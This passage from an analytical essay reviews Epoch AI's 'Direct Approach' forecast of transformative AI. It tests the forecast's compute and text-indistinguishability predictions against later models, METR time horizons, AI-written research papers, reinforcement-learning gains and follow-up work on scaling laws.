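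Barnett did make one prediction that events could easily have contradicted. He gave transformative AI about a 1% chance of arriving within four years (by May 2027). So far he is right, but his main argument was about the limits of existing hardware, not the difficulty of telling model text from human text. He estimated that all the AI hardware in the world was worth less than $75 billion and could perform about 10²² operations per second. Even if software as efficient as the human brain had suddenly appeared, this hardware could have run only about 10 million human-equivalent workers, compared with a human workforce of around 3 billion.

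The method's intermediate predictions offer a better test. Barnett and Besiroglu criticised biological forecasts for predicting only the arrival of human-level AI, which leaves nothing to check before then. Their formula predicts how much text a judge needs to tell a model from a human at any level of compute, and how fast that amount should grow.

### The predicted level

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. This is close to what the interactive model projected with its later inputs. The projection starts at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. If hardware improves by 30% a year, specialised chips add the median gain of 0.1 orders of magnitude, and spending grows by 63% a year, the middle of the original range, the largest training run of 2025 would use 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If spending instead grows by 196% a year, the middle of the later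 range, it would use 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The later range may have come from a mistake in converting percentages, but it has matched total compute better.

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have a loss gap of 0.085 nats, so an ideal judge would need about 21 tokens to tell its text from human text. With the refitted constants, the gap is 0.047 nats and the ideal judge would need about 37 tokens. The number for a human judge depends on the slowdown factor.

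| Slowdown factor | Tokens with the printed constants | Tokens with the refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210 | 370 |
| 53.1 (median of the poll) | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| 290 (85th percentile of the poll) | 6,000 | 11,000 |
| 530 (students reading GPT-2's text) | 11,000 | 20,000 |

These figures assume the algorithms of 2022. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year until 2025, the two figures at the median slowdown would rise to about 1,800 and 3,600 tokens. If xAI used half of its compute for reinforcement learning, which does not lower the loss on human text, the token counts would fall by only about a tenth.

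At the median slowdown, a base model trained with this much compute should pass as human for about a fifth of an average scientific paper, or up to two thirds with the refitted constants and better algorithms. The detection studies described earlier are compatible with this prediction, but also with almost any other value in the table. In Russell and colleagues' study, experts and novices judged the same articles, but the experts' accuracy suggests a low k-performance and the novices' accuracy suggests a very high one. Both groups also read text from chatbots, while the prediction is about base models.

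Automatic detectors can't supply the missing evidence. The base version of Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, fooled two commercial detectors. Using the constants as printed, the gap between its text and human text is 0.26 nats, slightly larger than Chinchilla's, so an ideal judge would need about seven tokens to identify it. The detectors evidently respond to chatbot style, so their failure on a base model doesn't show that its text is close to human text.

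Used without adjustment, the polled distributions for the slowdown and the length threshold give a 16% chance that Grok 4's compute was already enough for transformative AI, after allowing for better algorithms. With the refitted constants, the chance is 23%. Grok 4 was not transformative, which rules out the combinations of inputs that implied its compute was enough but leaves at least three quarters of the distribution.

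### The predicted pace

Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. If both trends continue, effective compute will grow 15-fold a year. K-performance should then grow by a factor of 1.5 a year with the printed constants and 1.6 with the refitted ones, doubling every 17 to 20 months.

Starting from Grok 4 and using the median slowdown, this growth rate gives dates for the compute requirements calculated earlier.

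| Length threshold | Date with the printed constants | Date with the refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens (one average paper) | Early 2028 | Mid-2026 |
| 21,000 tokens (median of the poll) | Mid-2031 | Early 2029 |

One of these dates, mid-2026, has already passed. The refitted law and the median slowdown together imply that a developer who kept to the trend could by then have trained a base model whose text passes as human over a whole scientific paper. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because the test requires long samples from the raw base model and well-trained judges. If a model of that scale exists and judges can identify its text within a page, either the slowdown is far below 53 or the refitted law fails at that scale.

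Researchers have measured a different kind of length much more carefully. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three months since 2024. Other groups later estimated a doubling time of around four months.

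The horizon grew by a factor of about 60 in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the formula predicts a factor of about three for k-performance over the same period.

The two measures need not grow together. METR's horizon is measured in hours of human work, including thinking and testing that don't appear in the final product, while k-performance counts only the tokens of the finished text. A model can also reach a long horizon by completing tasks in any style, but any departure from human habits lowers its k-performance. Mistakes affect the two measures differently as well. A programming agent that breaks its code can still complete the task if it sees a test fail and repairs the damage, but a mistake the judge has seen remains evidence that a model wrote the text, whatever the model writes next.

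In the simplest picture of a long task, a model has a constant chance of a fatal error at each step, and its horizon is inversely proportional to that chance. If the chance of a fatal error were proportional to the loss gap, horizons would double every 17 to 20 months. They have doubled several times faster, so fatal errors must have become rarer much faster than the gap has shrunk. The most likely explanation is that much of the gap consists of harmless differences in style, that models have learned to recover from errors, or that developers have improved models in ways the loss does not reflect. In any of these cases, a model becomes competent at long tasks well before its text becomes hard to tell from human text. The requirement would still be an upper bound, but it would become looser each year.

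This conclusion applies best to software, which supplies most of METR's tasks and is easy to check automatically. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) limits the claim in its title to easy-to-verify software engineering. The measurements are also reaching their limit. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicts that the measure will lose most of its meaning once models reliably complete month-long tasks.

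Models have looked less impressive on ordinary office work. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a test of six models on tasks from its own work. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A forecaster who replaced k-performance with the time horizon would therefore still have to show that success on automatically scored tasks carries over to work that isn't scored automatically.

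### Papers written by AI

Epoch AI chose the scientific paper as its threshold, and some researchers have now had AI systems write papers for expert readers. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Its system had produced the ideas, experiments and text, though people selected the three papers from a larger set. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

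*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the three papers received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and that the team withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepts a much smaller share of submissions than workshops do.

This is the closest anyone has come to the forecast's hypothetical test, but the reviewers were judging quality, not authorship. They might have accepted a paper they knew a machine had written, or rejected a dull one by a person. With one of three papers accepted, the system's true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

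Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) used stricter judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished projects intended for NeurIPS, another leading conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had carried out the original projects assessed the results and rejected both. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

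The original researchers knew far more about each question than a reviewer who sees only the finished paper. Two projects are too few to measure how much this knowledge matters, but the result fits the earlier worry that a judge who only reads may miss a lack of competence. It also fits the formula's prediction that models of this period would fall short of a full paper. It doesn't test the formula, though, because the agents used tools and were built on post-trained models. Both trials covered only machine learning.

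### Gains that bypass the loss

When Barnett and Besiroglu wrote their report, the main way to make a language model more capable was to train a larger one on more text. OpenAI's 2025 releases show how far this has changed. GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, came out in February, and GPT-5 followed in August. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute in total to train. But GPT-5 was much better at mathematics and programming.

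The formula predicts the reverse, that a model trained with half the compute should have a k-performance about 10% lower if both models use equally good algorithms. GPT-5's advantage came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This rewards correct answers, whether or not a person would have written them that way. It also teaches the model to generate a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more compute for each question. The scaling law for loss doesn't include the compute used for reinforcement learning or for answering questions.

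The forecast includes algorithmic progress, but only in the sense of reaching the same loss with less compute. Reinforcement learning doesn't do that, so these gains don't count. If forecasters counted every improvement as effective compute, the scaling law would be consistent with any outcome and couldn't be used to forecast.

A simple kind of extra compute, letting a model try a problem many times, shows how far ability can vary at a fixed loss. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this on 128 school mathematics problems with Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

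−ln(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

where C is training compute and the pass rate is the chance that at least one of the attempts succeeds. With a single attempt, E₀ was about 2, which would cap the pass rate at about 14% however much compute went into training. With a hundred attempts, E₀ was close to zero and the ceiling disappeared. The exponent α also rose, from about 0.12 with one attempt to about 0.3 with many, so extra training compute helped more.

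Giving a model more attempts at a problem can raise its score without changing its loss, so its measured ability depends on how people use it as well as on how closely it predicts text. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer, which again favours mathematics and programming.

If this route leads to transformative AI with less compute than the bound, the bound will have been correct but of little use. The interactive model's dates are more likely to be wrong, because the 5/7 rescaling assumed that the current type of model would remain dominant. That type is still dominant, but developers now train it in a way that the assumption didn't cover.

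Pretraining could become the limiting factor again. In its review of 2025, Redwood Research considers it plausible that reinforcement learning gives diminishing returns when developers keep applying it to the same pretrained model. In that case, further progress would need better pretrained models, and the loss gap would matter more than it did in 2025.

### What became of the method

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed testing their method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go by comparing the compute it implies for human-level play with the compute that successful programs used. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. For chess, it would require a scaling law for predicting human moves and a measurement of how many moves a strong player needs to identify a program. They acknowledged that the method had not yet been tested empirically. Its central step is still untested because the experiment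 on human judges has not been done.

Epoch AI maintained the interactive model for less than a year. In July 2023 it added the rescaling, and in August it fixed a bug that produced extremely low compute requirements in a small share of simulations. Until January 2024, the probabilities were adjusted to sum to 100% within this century, so the charts showed when transformative AI would arrive on the assumption that it would arrive by 2100. The log of changes ends in March 2024.

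Two months later, Convergence Analysis described the model as a proof of concept. Epoch AI warned readers not to take the output as its authors' overall view. In 2025 Barnett and Besiroglu left to co-found Mechanize, which builds environments for reinforcement learning, the kind of training their method leaves out.

Epoch AI's next large model, *GATE* (2025), instead simulates how investment in AI, automation and economic growth affect one another. It relates effective compute to the share of tasks in the economy that AI can perform. *GATE* credits this approach to Cotra and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The model counts compute for running AI models as well as for training them, so it can represent some of the gains that don't come from a lower loss.

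Users of *GATE* choose how much compute full automation requires. They could take that number from the Direct Approach, just as users of the interactive model could replace its requirement with the one from Bio Anchors, but a simulation can't show which number is right. *GATE* can also model investors who are unsure of the requirement and revise their beliefs as results come in. This resembles the update Epoch AI applied after early training runs failed to produce transformative AI.

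There seems to be no retrospective on the Direct Approach, but there is one on its rival, Cotra's biological anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that her biological comparisons fit the progress since 2020 well, and looks for other reasons why her dates now seem too late. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Davidson's related model with data for 2020 to 2025. A similar comparison could test the Direct Approach's projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, but not its slowdown factor or length threshold, for which there are no data.

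Changes in model structure have also moved other forecasts more than events have. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that changes to the model shifted its median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years in eight months. These changes affected the forecasters' views more than new evidence from the same period did. Forecasts from the notebook and the interactive model differ by even more, though both use the Direct Approach.

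Barnett and Besiroglu also recommended studying how loss relates to benchmark results, and this work has progressed the most. In his May 2023 essay, Barnett cited an analysis in which David Owen found that the loss predicted by scaling laws was a fairly good guide to performance on most of the tasks he studied. Later researchers asked whether forecasters need to use loss at all.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They first rescaled the scores on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counted as zero. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, they then fitted

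−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α

with separate constants for each benchmark. They used runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average, though by almost six on a set of school mathematics problems.

Krajewski and colleagues call their method direct because it predicts accuracy without first predicting the loss. Barnett and Besiroglu used the word differently, for a method that interprets the loss. Krajewski and colleagues found that predicting the loss and then converting it to accuracy worked less well, because the errors of the two steps compound. The Direct Approach has more steps than that two-step method and extrapolates much further.

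Their formula also avoids having to estimate the entropy of text, because perfect accuracy is a known ceiling (apart from mislabelled questions). But a perfect score on a benchmark shows only that a model can answer those questions. K-performance was an attempt to find a measure that applies to any task and has a natural threshold for human-level ability, and a curve for each benchmark doesn't provide such a measure.

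Schaeffer and colleagues' results are more favourable to using likelihood. They compared three ways to predict the largest Pythia model's performance from that of smaller ones, using compute, model size and data, or the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution. All three were about equally accurate. But the constants in the compute formula became stable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the largest model's compute, while those in the formula based on worked solutions were already stable with models that used 100,000 times less compute than the largest.

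This suggests that the probability a model gives to the right kind of text indicates its ability over a wide range of scales, as Barnett and Besiroglu hoped. A forecaster would still have to predict that probability for a model that nobody has trained, which would mean using the two-step procedure that Krajewski and colleagues found less accurate. The Pythia models were also trained without reinforcement learning, so the relationship may not hold for the systems that developers now release.
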